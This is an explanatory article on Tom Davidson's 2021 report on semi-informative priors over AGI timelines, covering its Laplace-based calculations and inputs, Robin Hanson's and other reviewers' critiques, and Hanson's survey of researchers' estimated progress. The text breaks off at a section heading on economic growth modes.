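# Robin Hanson's Review of Tom Davidson's "Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines"

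## What did Davidson's report claim, and how does its calculation work?

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* forecasts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which published the report on 25 March 2021 with reviews by outside academics, including the economist Robin Hanson. The organisation funds work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted some idea of how soon such AI might appear. Davidson's main estimate is about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

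AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. This could be a single system or a collection of narrower systems that covers all the tasks between them. Davidson chose the year 2036 so he could compare his estimate with one from 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%.

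Davidson's forecast uses unusually little information. Suppose someone went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, from which most people date the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much labour and computation has gone into AI research, and whether AGI exists yet. They can also use common sense and the general history of technology, but not news of what AI systems can do, the opinions of AI researchers, or estimates of how far along the field is. The forecast is the probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI by some later year.

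The answer is a prior, a probability one assigns before considering a given body of evidence, although this one already accounts for the absence of AGI at the end of 2020. Davidson offers it as a starting point, which readers can adjust up or down based on everything the isolated person missed.

### Laplace's rule and the 20% answer

The calculation starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's question of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the N days so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance p of a sunrise, and initially considered every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Updating on N sunrises then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that the sun rises tomorrow, which is his rule of succession. This equals the fraction of days with a sunrise if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and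 one without. Without those two days, the fraction would be N/N, which would make you certain of the next sunrise after seeing only three.

For AGI, a trial is a year of research and the outcome that keeps repeating is failure. By 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance that the next year fails too is 65/66, then 66/67 for the year after, and so on for the 16 years to the end of 2036:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

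That leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036. (The product in the report runs one factor too far, to 81/82, but the rounded answer is the same.)

Davidson thinks 20% is too high and attributes the excess to the rule's starting assumption. If belief is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of p is one half, so the rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, and people knew this in 1956. The 64 failures lower the estimate a lot, but they are the only thing that does. Someone who expected AGI to be hard from the outset would have a second reason for doubt, which Laplace's rule can't take into account.

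Another problem is that the first trial gets a 50% chance of success however long a trial is. The chance of AGI in the first decade is therefore 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials, though nothing about AGI is different.

### The four inputs

Davidson's remedy is to keep Laplace's machinery and open up four settings that the simple version fixes in advance.

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures. Laplace's rule makes it 1/2. Davidson's central value, for trials of one year, is 1/300.
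- The number of virtual successes sets how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The name comes from the imaginary observations in Laplace's rule, which has one virtual success. Take someone who starts at 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success the estimate drops to 1/200. With ten it hardly moves, to 1/110.
- The regime start-time is the date from which failed trials count. Failures before it should say very little about the chances after it. The report mostly uses 1956.
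- The trial definition fixes what counts as one attempt, which could be a calendar year or some percentage increase in research or computation.

When common sense and comparisons with past technologies supply these values, in place of complete ignorance, Davidson calls the resulting forecast a semi-informative prior.

### The update rule

Laplace's even spread belongs to a family of curves, the beta distributions, which are convenient for describing beliefs about an unknown probability. Each has two parameters. Here α is the number of virtual successes and β the number of virtual failures, and the average value of p is α/(α + β), which is the first-trial probability. Seeing n real failures just adds n to β. Writing E(p) for the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds:

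E(p) = α/(α + β + n)

Now let γ stand for (α + β)/α, so that the first-trial probability is 1/γ, and divide top and bottom by α:

E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α)

This form separates two sources of doubt. γ measures how hard the task looked before anyone tried, and n/α measures how much doubt the failures have added since. Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. With one virtual success, her estimate of the daily chance of rain falls to 1/12 if she began at 1/2, but only to 1/60 if she began at 1/50. In the second case she already expected little rain, so she learns little from ten dry days.

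The value of p stays fixed throughout the calculation, and only the estimate of it changes. In its illustrated guide to the report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI warns against confusing p with its estimate.

Getting from one year to several takes one more step, and with α = 1 it is short. After n failures the next trial fails with probability (γ + n − 1)/(γ + n). If it does fail, the one after fails with probability (γ + n)/(γ + n + 1). Multiply m of these fractions together and each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, leaving (γ + n − 1)/(γ + n + m − 1). The chance of a success somewhere in those m trials is whatever remains:

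m/(γ + n + m − 1)

Laplace's case has γ = 2 and gives 16/81, the 20% from before. Davidson's central case has γ = 300:

16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%

(Epoch AI gives the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the output of this sum. The input is 1/300.)

The 64 failures contribute little here. Without them the answer is 16/315, or 5.1%, so six decades without AGI lower the forecast by less than one percentage point. Nearly all of the fall from 20% to 4% comes from replacing 1/2 with 1/300. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to even odds of AGI within 299 years of starting, and a 25% chance within the first hundred. Davidson concludes that failure to date is weak evidence against AGI by 2036. On his framework, anyone whose forecast is much below 5% is assuming it would have made sense in 1956 to think AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands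 of years.

The problem with units also disappears if one chooses the first-trial probability to match a given chance of success over a fixed period. Suppose the first 20 years of effort had a 10% chance of success. Then γ is 181 for yearly trials and 2,161 for monthly ones, and the formula gives a 6.2% chance of success by 2036 in both cases.

A constant chance per year is still a strange assumption for a project that presumably has to pass through stages. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson therefore also modelled AGI as a set of independent tasks that all have to succeed, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%. The estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with a hundred, because this model moves probability from the early years, which have already passed, to later ones. The model assumes no knowledge of how many tasks were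 unfinished in 2020, and someone who thought several were would get a lower number.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort in a field that grows quickly, so Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take, and he supports the choice with a standard economic model of research. In that model, the level of technology A grows at the rate δLA^φ, where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ describes how much past progress helps or hinders new progress. If φ is below 1, each 1% increase in total researcher-years raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson assumes that equal percentage increases in A have an equal, unknown chance of producing AGI.

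Davidson sets the first-trial probability for the new unit so that the forecast would match the calendar-year one if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research and development from 1930 to 2014. His preferred estimate of AI's actual growth, based on counts of published papers, is about 11%. At that rate, each calendar year contains roughly two and a half times as many trials as it would at 4.3%. As a quick check, counting the past as 160 years of 4.3% growth and the next 16 years as 40 gives 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8.0%, compared with Davidson's own figure of 7.9%. The forecast rises by less than a factor of two and a half because faster growth also means more past failures.

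His third definition is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. The count begins with what one dollar would buy in 1956 and runs up to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost about $4.6 million to train. By then, the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 10^11. For the years to 2036, Davidson assumed a further hundredfold fall in price and a largest training run costing either $100 million or $100 billion. He also needed to convert research into computation. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over that period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. The central first-trial probability then gives 7% with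 the cheaper training run and 13% with the more expensive one.

The central figure for computation is higher than either, at 15%, because Davidson averaged this method with three others that take their scale from biology:

- One gives AGI even odds by the time a training run matches the computation in a human brain over 30 years, about 10^24 operations. It yields 12%.
- Another gives even odds by 10^41 operations, an estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, and starts counting only at 10^21, about two weeks of a human brain. Training runs had passed that mark only recently, so there are few failures to count, and the result is about 17%.
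- The last spreads most of its probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between those two points, and yields 22%.

Davidson admits that these methods depart from the spirit of the exercise, since the person in isolation was not supposed to have estimates of how much computation AGI requires. The highest of the three central figures therefore relies on the kind of evidence the report set out to exclude.

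### Combining the rules

There are now several rules, with central answers of 4%, 8% and 15%, and no decisive reason to pick one. Davidson puts a hyperprior over them, giving each rule an initial weight. He then revises the weights according to how much probability each rule had put on the actual outcome, no AGI by 2020.

He first thought the revision was optional, but then found that leaving it out leads to contradictions. Suppose a button either makes a sound half the time you press it or never makes one, and you give each possibility 50%. If you never revise those weights, you will put the chance of a sound at 25% on every press, which makes the chance of three silent presses 0.75³, or 42%. But you also believe there is a 50% chance that the button never sounds, so the chance of three silent presses must be at least 50%.

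The same method can allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible. In one example, that possibility starts with a 20% weight and the calendar-year rule, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, gets the other 80%. The rule gave an 82% chance of no AGI by 2020, against 100% if AGI is impossible, so the weight on impossibility rises to 23% and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. If the first-trial probability is 1/10 instead, the 64 failures are much less likely under the rule, and the weight on impossibility rises to 67%.

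The final estimates use these inputs:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (yearly trials) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Start-time | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on a late start | 20% on 1956, 80% on a late start |
| Initial weight: calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight: researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight: computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
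| Initial weight: AGI impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The headline figures of 1%, 8% and 18% come from rounding the 2036 row. Davidson acknowledges that he set the initial weights by intuition. He considers the two outer columns quite extreme because each shifts several independent inputs in the same direction.

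## What did Hanson's review say, and how did Davidson reply?

Open Philanthropy had outside academics review a draft of Davidson's report before publication. One reviewer, Robin Hanson, teaches economics at George Mason University and has long written about the effects of advanced AI. Davidson cites his 2001 model of how machine intelligence could speed up economic growth. The other reviewers were Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who studies reasoning about uncertainty, and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who wrote a joint review. Davidson thanks all four in Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the blog post accompanying the full report, and he appended a response to each review.

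Halpern's review consists of answers to a questionnaire. The questions included whether some other estimate would have been more appropriate and whether anything needed fixing before publication. Open Philanthropy reviewed a later report on AI risk in a similar way. It said in the instructions on one reviewer's form, Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), that it planned to share the answers with the author by default, to help improve the next version.

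The draft's numbers were close to the final ones. Halpern's form lists a range of 1% to 17% and a central estimate of around 7%, and Hájek and Strasser quote 7.3%. Davidson published a range of 1% to 18% and a central estimate of about 8%.

Hanson dated his review 9 December 2020, three and a half months before publication. Others have since quoted its opening, which is about presentation, and a more serious passage about which of the model's outputs deserve trust. A pseudonymous commenter, nostalgebraist, quoted the second passage in a comment on *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), by Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, along with a line in which Holden Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had "commissioned" the reviews. His wording does not establish whether Open Philanthropy paid for them. Neither passage gives a probability of Hanson's own or discusses the first-trial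 probability, the start date or the outside view, meaning a forecast based on comparable past cases.

### Scattered assumptions

Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, begins by describing an ideal mathematical paper, whose abstract and introduction set out the assumptions and conclusions. A reader who trusts the author not to make mistakes can update on those and skip the rest. In a less ideal paper, the key assumptions are "scattered throughout the paper", so the reader has to dig for them. Hanson presumably thought Davidson's draft was of this less ideal kind.

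The published version has an executive summary that helps by putting the main inputs and results in tables. But the complaint is still partly fair, because the summary gives the right forecast with a slightly wrong account of what produced it. In the central case, the summary lists a 15% weight on a start-time of 2000, but the full list of inputs, in one of the last appendices, has no central rule that starts in 2000. The 15% belongs to the rule based on evolutionary computation, whose late start is defined by an amount of computation rather than a year. Readers also need that appendix to learn that this rule gets half of the total weight on computation, or that the low-end case uses 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1.

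### The trouble with low percentiles

Hanson also complains that the framework "abstracts too much from important details" for this application. He imagines that the true distribution for AGI's arrival is "some generic lump", with little probability at first, then more, then less again. The model's distribution instead peaks at the start and then falls. Hanson expects this mismatch to cause the largest errors at the lowest percentiles. He would be more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate a median, but Davidson mainly uses it to estimate low percentiles.

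Under the calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300, for example, 2036 is only at about the 4th percentile of possible dates for AGI. After 64 failures, the chance of success within m more years is m/(363 + m). That reaches one half when m is 363, so the median date is 2383.

Hanson calls the model's curve an exponential, which isn't quite right. Davidson's preferred curve has a much longer tail, because repeated failure lowers the estimated chance of success. Like an exponential, though, it falls from the start, which is the feature that matters here.

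The quoted passage has no numbers, so this example is made up. A log-normal distribution is one kind of lump, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If that bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the median is 299 years after 1956, as in Davidson's central calendar-year case, then the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020, is about 0.3%. Davidson's figure is 4.2%. Two people could therefore agree exactly about the median and disagree more than tenfold about 2036. For any date after the median, their original forecasts would both be above 50%, so they couldn't differ by a factor of two.

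Davidson's report has an appendix on this general issue, although he doesn't present it as a reply to Hanson. He argues that a different family of curves would change the 2036 forecast by less than a factor of two if one keeps the same views about how hard AGI is, what to learn from past failure and how fast research inputs will grow. He suggests that one way to keep those views the same is to hold fixed the chance of AGI in the first hundred years.

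He tried a curve that stays flat instead of falling. The forecast rose from 4.2% to 5.3% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 8.9% to 16% with 1/100, which is close to his limit of a factor of two. For curves that rise at first, he relies on the model in which AGI requires several separate tasks, which also stayed within that limit.

The log-normal example supports Davidson on his own terms. If the distribution keeps its shape but is shifted so that the chance of AGI in the first hundred years is 25%, as in his central case, the forecast for 2036 becomes 7.7%, a little less than double his 4.2%.

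The same lump gives 0.3% if you hold the median fixed and 7.7% if you hold the chance of early success fixed. Davidson's defence holds the chance of early success fixed, but that 25% is a low percentile, the kind of number Hanson doubts the model can supply. Davidson didn't get it from the curve, though. He chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies. Anyone who finds those comparisons convincing has a reason to hold the early chance fixed, but otherwise Hanson's problem remains. The example also shows that you can't tell from Hanson's objection alone whether 8% is too high or too low.

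Another reason Davidson resists lumps is that a narrow one makes some period especially likely, and he thinks nobody in 1956 could reasonably have singled out particular years of the next century that way. He rejects the ordinary bell curve because its tail falls so steeply that anyone using it would become more confident that AGI was about to arrive the longer it failed to, even after 500 years.

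Davidson is less firm about other lump-shaped distributions. He says a log-normal distribution over research effort or computation might be reasonable if there were some end-point by which AGI should have arrived. He also lists it, along with the gamma distribution, among alternatives he had looked at only very quickly. He describes his argument as not "water-tight" and admits that he spent most of the project working inside his own framework. He therefore largely left the distributions most like Hanson's lump for other people to try.

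However, Hanson may have been too generous about the medians. Under the calendar-year rule, changing the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/1000 moves the median from 2183 to 3083.

### Halpern, Hájek and Strasser

Halpern called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will be developed, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He objected to the goal of producing a single estimate, though he thought this one was probably as reasonable as any other.

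Halpern wanted forecasts to distinguish between a coin you know is fair and a coin you know nothing about, since both get a probability of 1/2 for heads. Davidson's hyperprior starts with several rival rules, which could show how unsure he is, but it loses that information by averaging them into one number. Halpern would keep the whole weighted set of probability measures and use it to choose between actions. His preferred method is to minimise weighted regret, where regret is the gap between what an action yields and what the best available action would have yielded.

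Davidson answered with a toy example about whether to invest in AI safety research. Investing has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. Of five equally weighted probability measures, four put AGI far away and one puts it near. The expected payoff from investing is 3/5, less than the 1 from not investing, so someone who maximises expected utility does not invest. But the maximum regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so someone who minimises the worst regret invests.

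The two methods differ even more than this suggests. If a hundred measures have equal weight and only one puts AGI near, the person minimising regret still invests. That changes only if the evidence cuts the weight on that one measure to less than half the weight on each of the others.

Davidson granted that merging the measures suits people who maximise expected utility but may not suit others. He had wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and comparing decision rules would have meant specifying what people could do about AGI and how much each outcome was worth. Halpern also suspected that ten smart people would think of relevant factors the report had missed. His examples included a government hostile to AI research and a pre-emptive attack on a country that had made a breakthrough. Davidson agreed that the report probably leaves things out, and said readers should treat it as one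 perspective on the question.

Hájek and Strasser objected that 7.3% was too precise, given how vague the question was and how many judgment calls went into the answer. They wanted a wider range, and raised the possibility that the evidence doesn't justify any exact probability. On that view, a person's belief should itself be imprecise, so a range of 1% to 18% wouldn't mean that each person may pick a number within it.

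The documented changes to the report are small. Davidson reworded two passages that Halpern had found unclear. In the footnotes to the copy on Open Philanthropy's old website, he thanks Hájek and Strasser for "making the link with reference classes", the groups of past cases he compares AGI with. In another footnote, he lists other classes that reviewers had suggested, including ancient ambitions, like immortality and making cheap gold from lead, and the growth of the world economy. He doesn't name those reviewers, and he wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities the classes would imply.

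A dispute arose in September 2022 over how critical the reviews were. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was offering up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who had prompted Davidson's project, gave AGI a 20% chance by 2043 and cited Davidson's 8% by 2036 as one of his reasons. Commenting on the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues, nostalgebraist asked why the reviews hadn't changed anyone's mind. Nostalgebraist read all three as strongly negative, in the sense that someone who agreed with them wouldn't use the report to guide decisions as Karnofsky and Beckstead did.

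Davidson replied that the quotations from Halpern and from Hájek and Strasser were about precision and the use of a single probability measure, and didn't suggest that the estimate was too high or too low. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, had already noted that the reviews offered no alternative answers. This defence is weaker against Hanson's review, which Davidson's comment didn't mention. Someone could accept Halpern's objection and still keep 8% as the middle of a vague range, but if Hanson is right about low percentiles, the model is least reliable for estimates like the 8%.

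## How much do the first-trial probability and the start date change the forecast?

Davidson's favoured range for the first-trial probability runs from 1/1000 to 1/100. If you count yearly trials from 1956, with one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.5% at the bottom of that range, 4.2% at his central value of 1/300 and 8.9% at the top. No other input changes the calendar-year forecast as much, so the forecast depends heavily on how he chose the range.

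### The four reference classes

Davidson looks for groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect, works out what first-trial probability would suit each group, and informally gives more weight to the groups he finds more relevant. He calls all four of his arguments fairly weak, since he put most of his effort into the framework and used readily available data.

| Reference class | Evidence | Value it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
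|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Past successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected per decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two cases in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
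| Notable mathematical conjectures | Records of how long they stayed open | About 1/170 | Least |

The supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* gives the evidence for the first class. It lists advances such as going from Lavoisier's chemistry textbook in 1789 to Mendeleev's periodic table in 1871, and from no powered flight in 1900 to a man on the moon in 1969. The listed advances took a mean of 78 years and a median of 75. A 50% chance of success within 75 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76. Davidson thinks the list suggests a probability between 1/100 and 1/50, and he takes 1/50 as his optimistic estimate.

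He has several reasons for the lower estimate of 1/300. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list, and it may require several separate breakthroughs or thousands of specialised systems. Fields may also do better when they explore freely than when they pursue a goal set in advance. He puts a number only on the correction for selection bias, cutting the estimate by a factor of three because he picked the examples for having succeeded.

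That factor is a guess, because a list of successes can't show how often such projects fail. All but two of the listed advances took less than a century, while 1/300 gives AGI a 25% chance in its first century. Using the factor is therefore roughly equivalent to assuming that three in ten ambitious projects go like the ones on the list and the other seven never succeed. Davidson suggests, as future work, listing the central aims of scientific fields and counting how many they achieved.

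The dates are also a poor match for AGI. The steam entry runs from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of American power. The solar entry runs from the first panel in 1881 to 2017, when panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity. These entries measure how long an existing invention took to spread, whereas the count for AGI begins before anyone has invented it. Another entry runs from 1895 to around 1970, when physicists completed the standard model, the theory of every fundamental force except gravity. No physicist in 1895 could have been aiming at that theory.

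The technologies under development in 2020 provide a check on the method, which would predict an implausible run of breakthroughs if it gave every ambitious project a high chance of success. Davidson thinks his assumptions about those projects require a first-trial probability below 1/100, but that limit looks high. Under his update rule, ten new projects at 1/100 would produce about 0.9 expected successes in their first decade. The expected number per decade falls to 0.5 only after each project has failed for about 90 years. Davidson gives very little weight to the exact figures.

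Davidson assumes that work has been transformed twice and that the chance of another transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one development that could transform work, so its chance should be lower than the chance that some such development occurs. But two cases are very few, and Davidson grants that perhaps neither had an impact comparable to AGI's.

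The conjectures have the best data but the least obvious connection to AGI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Using that value for AGI would give a 6.4% chance of AGI by 2036.

The top of the favoured range therefore has some support, since the limits of 1/100 and 1/130 roughly agree. No reference class produces the bottom, 1/1000, which comes from a judgment about overconfidence. At 1/3000, AGI would have had a 3% chance in its first century, and Davidson thinks going lower would dismiss a serious scientific field too confidently. He would probably stay above 1/1000, where the chance is 9%. He also says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more, and a factor of three around 1/300 already covers nearly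 the whole range.

An error in the calendar-year first-trial probability carries over to all the other trial definitions except those based on biology, because Davidson scales their first-trial probabilities from it. With AI research growing at 11% a year, raising the calendar-year probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 increases the researcher-year forecast from 3.3% to 13%. With trials defined by computation and a $100 billion training run, the same change increases the forecast from 5.5% to 20%. Epoch AI considers the reference classes and the upward adjustments from these other trial definitions the most important part of the framework.

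### Moving the start date

The start date matters much less than the first-trial probability, at least for calendar years. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for different start dates. Davidson's own table has no row for 1900, so the 1900 figures come from applying his formula.

| Start-time | First-trial probability 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 12% |
| 1956 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% |
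| 1945 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| 1900 | 1.4% | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| 1650 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 5000 BC | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

Davidson gives a reason for each start date. Around 2000, $1 billion could first buy a machine with roughly the computing power of a human brain. The first digital computer dates from 1945, and around 1650 philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. The case for 5000 BC is that people have always tried to automate their work, and AGI would complete that effort.

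Changing the start date changes only n, the number of failures so far. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(γ + n + 15), where 1/γ is the first-trial probability, so adding a failure has the same effect as adding 1 to γ. Starting in 1900 instead of 1956 adds 56 failures. A 1900 start with a first-trial probability of 1/300 thus gives the same forecast as a 1956 start with 1/356, and the two forecasts stay equal after every later failure. With 0.5 virtual successes, each failure counts double, so the equivalent probability for a 1956 start is 1/412. This is why Davidson suggests that people who find an early start plausible can keep 1956 and lower their first-trial probability a little.

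The bottom row of the table is misleading because it treats a year in the ancient world as equal to a year of modern research. Davidson corrects for this by weighting each year by world population, by growth in the world economy, or by growth in French output per person, which he uses as a rough measure of technological progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then amount to 139 to 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is about 3% under all three weightings.

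A later start date raises the forecast. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 removes 44 failures, which has the same effect as keeping 1956 and raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/256, or from 1/100 to 1/56. This adds about half a percentage point to the forecast at 1/300 and about three points at 1/100, because 44 is a small share of 300 but almost half of 100.

The late start and the higher first-trial probability imply different things about the past. A rule that started in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/56 would have assigned only a 46% chance to no AGI by 2020, compared with 83% for a rule that started in 2000 at 1/100. When Davidson updates the weights in his hyperprior, a late-start rule therefore keeps more of its weight than an early-start rule that makes the same forecast.

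A late start changes the forecast more when a trial is an increase in research or computation, because those inputs grew so quickly that a late start removes more failures. With a high first-trial probability and fast growth, starting in 2000 raises the researcher-year forecast from 15% to 25% and the computation forecast from 22% to 28%, the highest figure in Davidson's summary. The computation forecast rises less partly because the 22% already gives half its weight to a late start.

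Using 0.5 virtual successes has the opposite effect and would cut the 15% forecast for researcher-years to 9%. Davidson takes both changes somewhat seriously and treats them as roughly cancelling out. Readers persuaded by only one could reach a noticeably different forecast.

### Could AGI have arrived in 1957?

From the standpoint of 1956, the update rule makes the first year the most likely one for AGI, because a later year can produce the first AGI only if all the earlier ones failed. But research accumulates, so a year without AGI usually leaves the field further along. Epoch AI calls the assumption of a constant chance "somewhat dubious", and Davidson agrees that it is unrealistic. He answers the objection in the report, and at greater length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser.

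One of Davidson's answers is to start counting later. If you think AGI had no chance in the first ten years, you can start in 1966. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.3%. He admits that the fix is crude, because the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping in 1966. But it shows that the start date makes little difference when the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, the rule puts only 3% of its probability on the first ten years and 9% on the first thirty, so ruling out those years moves little probability to later ones.

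He also points to his model of AGI as a set of independent tasks. In the two-task case, each task has a first-trial probability of 1/100, which keeps the first-century chance of AGI at 25%. The chance that a given task is complete after n years is n/(99 + n). Both are complete by 2020 with probability (64/163)², or 15.4%, and by 2036 with probability (80/179)², or 20.0%. Given no AGI by 2020, the chance by 2036 is then:

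(20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4) ≈ 5.4%

Davidson also tried a stricter version, in which the steps must happen in a fixed order, at most one per year. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI stayed low for longer, then overtook the chance under the original rule after about 50 years. From then on, the two differed by no more than a factor of about two.

These models address the objection about the early years, but knowing how many tasks remained in 2020 would matter far more. In one of Davidson's appendices, each task has Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 and has gone 64 years without success. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one task remains, 4% if two do and 0.8% if three do. Those figures depend heavily on the tasks being independent, which he considers an aggressive assumption. Even if 997 of 1,000 tasks were already complete, that would not raise the model's probability of completing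 the last three.

His most general answer is that the framework doesn't need the trials. You can treat it as a curve showing the probability of AGI at each level of effort, and ask whether that curve is reasonable, without believing that research consists of identical attempts.

His factor-of-two limit on how much other curves could change the forecast depends on holding the chance of AGI in the first hundred years fixed. Davidson notes that holding the chance over 500 years fixed instead can lower the forecast, sometimes by a lot. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and AGI split into a hundred independent tasks, matching the original rule's chance over the first hundred years raises the forecast for 2036 from 1.5% to 2.9%, while matching its chance over 500 years lowers it to about 0.1%. The second version implies that AGI had almost no chance in its first century. Davidson thinks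 it would be unreasonable to be confident of that, given the record of other scientific fields, but he allows for it by putting extra weight on AGI being impossible.

In an online discussion of the guide, its author at Epoch AI defended the report, arguing that the first-trial probability and the reference classes largely determine the forecast, so the assumption of a constant chance has little effect. That is right if you accept something like a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of trying. The main evidence for that number is the list of past successes, with a guessed correction for failures.

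## Is an outside view from 1956 a good guide to when AGI will arrive?

Even a perfectly chosen first-trial probability would leave out most of what people know about AI, because the person isolated since 1956 can't tell how close the field is to AGI or how fast it is getting closer. Davidson grants that some people consider evidence about that distance and speed the most important. Anyone who thinks researchers can measure both could defend a forecast well below 5% without claiming that AGI looked hundreds of years away in 1956.

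Davidson also thought the omission made the framework's near-term probabilities of AGI too high. The best AI systems in 2021 were not nearly as capable as AGI, which made AGI less likely in the next few years.

Hanson had been publishing outside views of his own since 1998. One is based on researchers' estimates of how far they have come, evidence that Davidson excluded. The other is based on the history of economic growth and hardly involves AI research.

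### Asking researchers how far they have come

Hanson worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and then NASA from 1985 to 1993. After returning to his old field for a conference, Hanson (2012) guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. He concluded that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

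Until 2017, he kept asking experts he met, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers. The last column below extrapolates some of them linearly.

| Subfield and year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years | Human level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction, 2013 | All of it, more than 20 years ago | Already |
| Natural language processing, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Knowledge representation, 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
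| Analogical reasoning, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Human-understandable explanation, 2017 | Under 0.5% | After 5997 |

The date this gives for AGI depends on which subfields count. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) states the usual assumption that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. But a few subfields might be enough, or AGI might need some that don't exist yet. AGI would arrive in 2093 if language were enough, but would take another four thousand years if it needed every subfield in the table.

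The straight line also assumes a steady pace, and the later answers cast doubt on that. AI Impacts writes in its summary that only one respondent saw acceleration, but the table on the same page lists four. Three of the four answered in 2015 and 2016, and according to Hanson's notes, all three described a speed-up within the previous two to five years. Nobody who answered after them reported a slowdown.

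Hanson guarded against one bias by asking about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier. Otherwise, someone looking back could define the field by whatever went well.

A more common objection is that AI researchers give much shorter times, often 40 or 50 years, when asked directly when human-level AI will arrive. Hanson accepts this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) but doubts the answers. In one survey, the estimated time until most people lose their jobs was about twice as long as the estimated time until computers can do almost everything. Hanson thinks people neglect messy details when a question is abstract and distant, whereas someone who has spent 20 years on a hard problem knows what remains unsolved.

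This is a good reason to distrust the 50-year answers, but it gives less support to the survey. You can't tell from a list of unsolved problems whether one method will solve many of them together. Hanson himself says past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. Large language models plausibly break that pattern, because a single system now works on language, analogies and question answering, which his respondents assessed as separate fields.

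### Economic history as a series of growth modes

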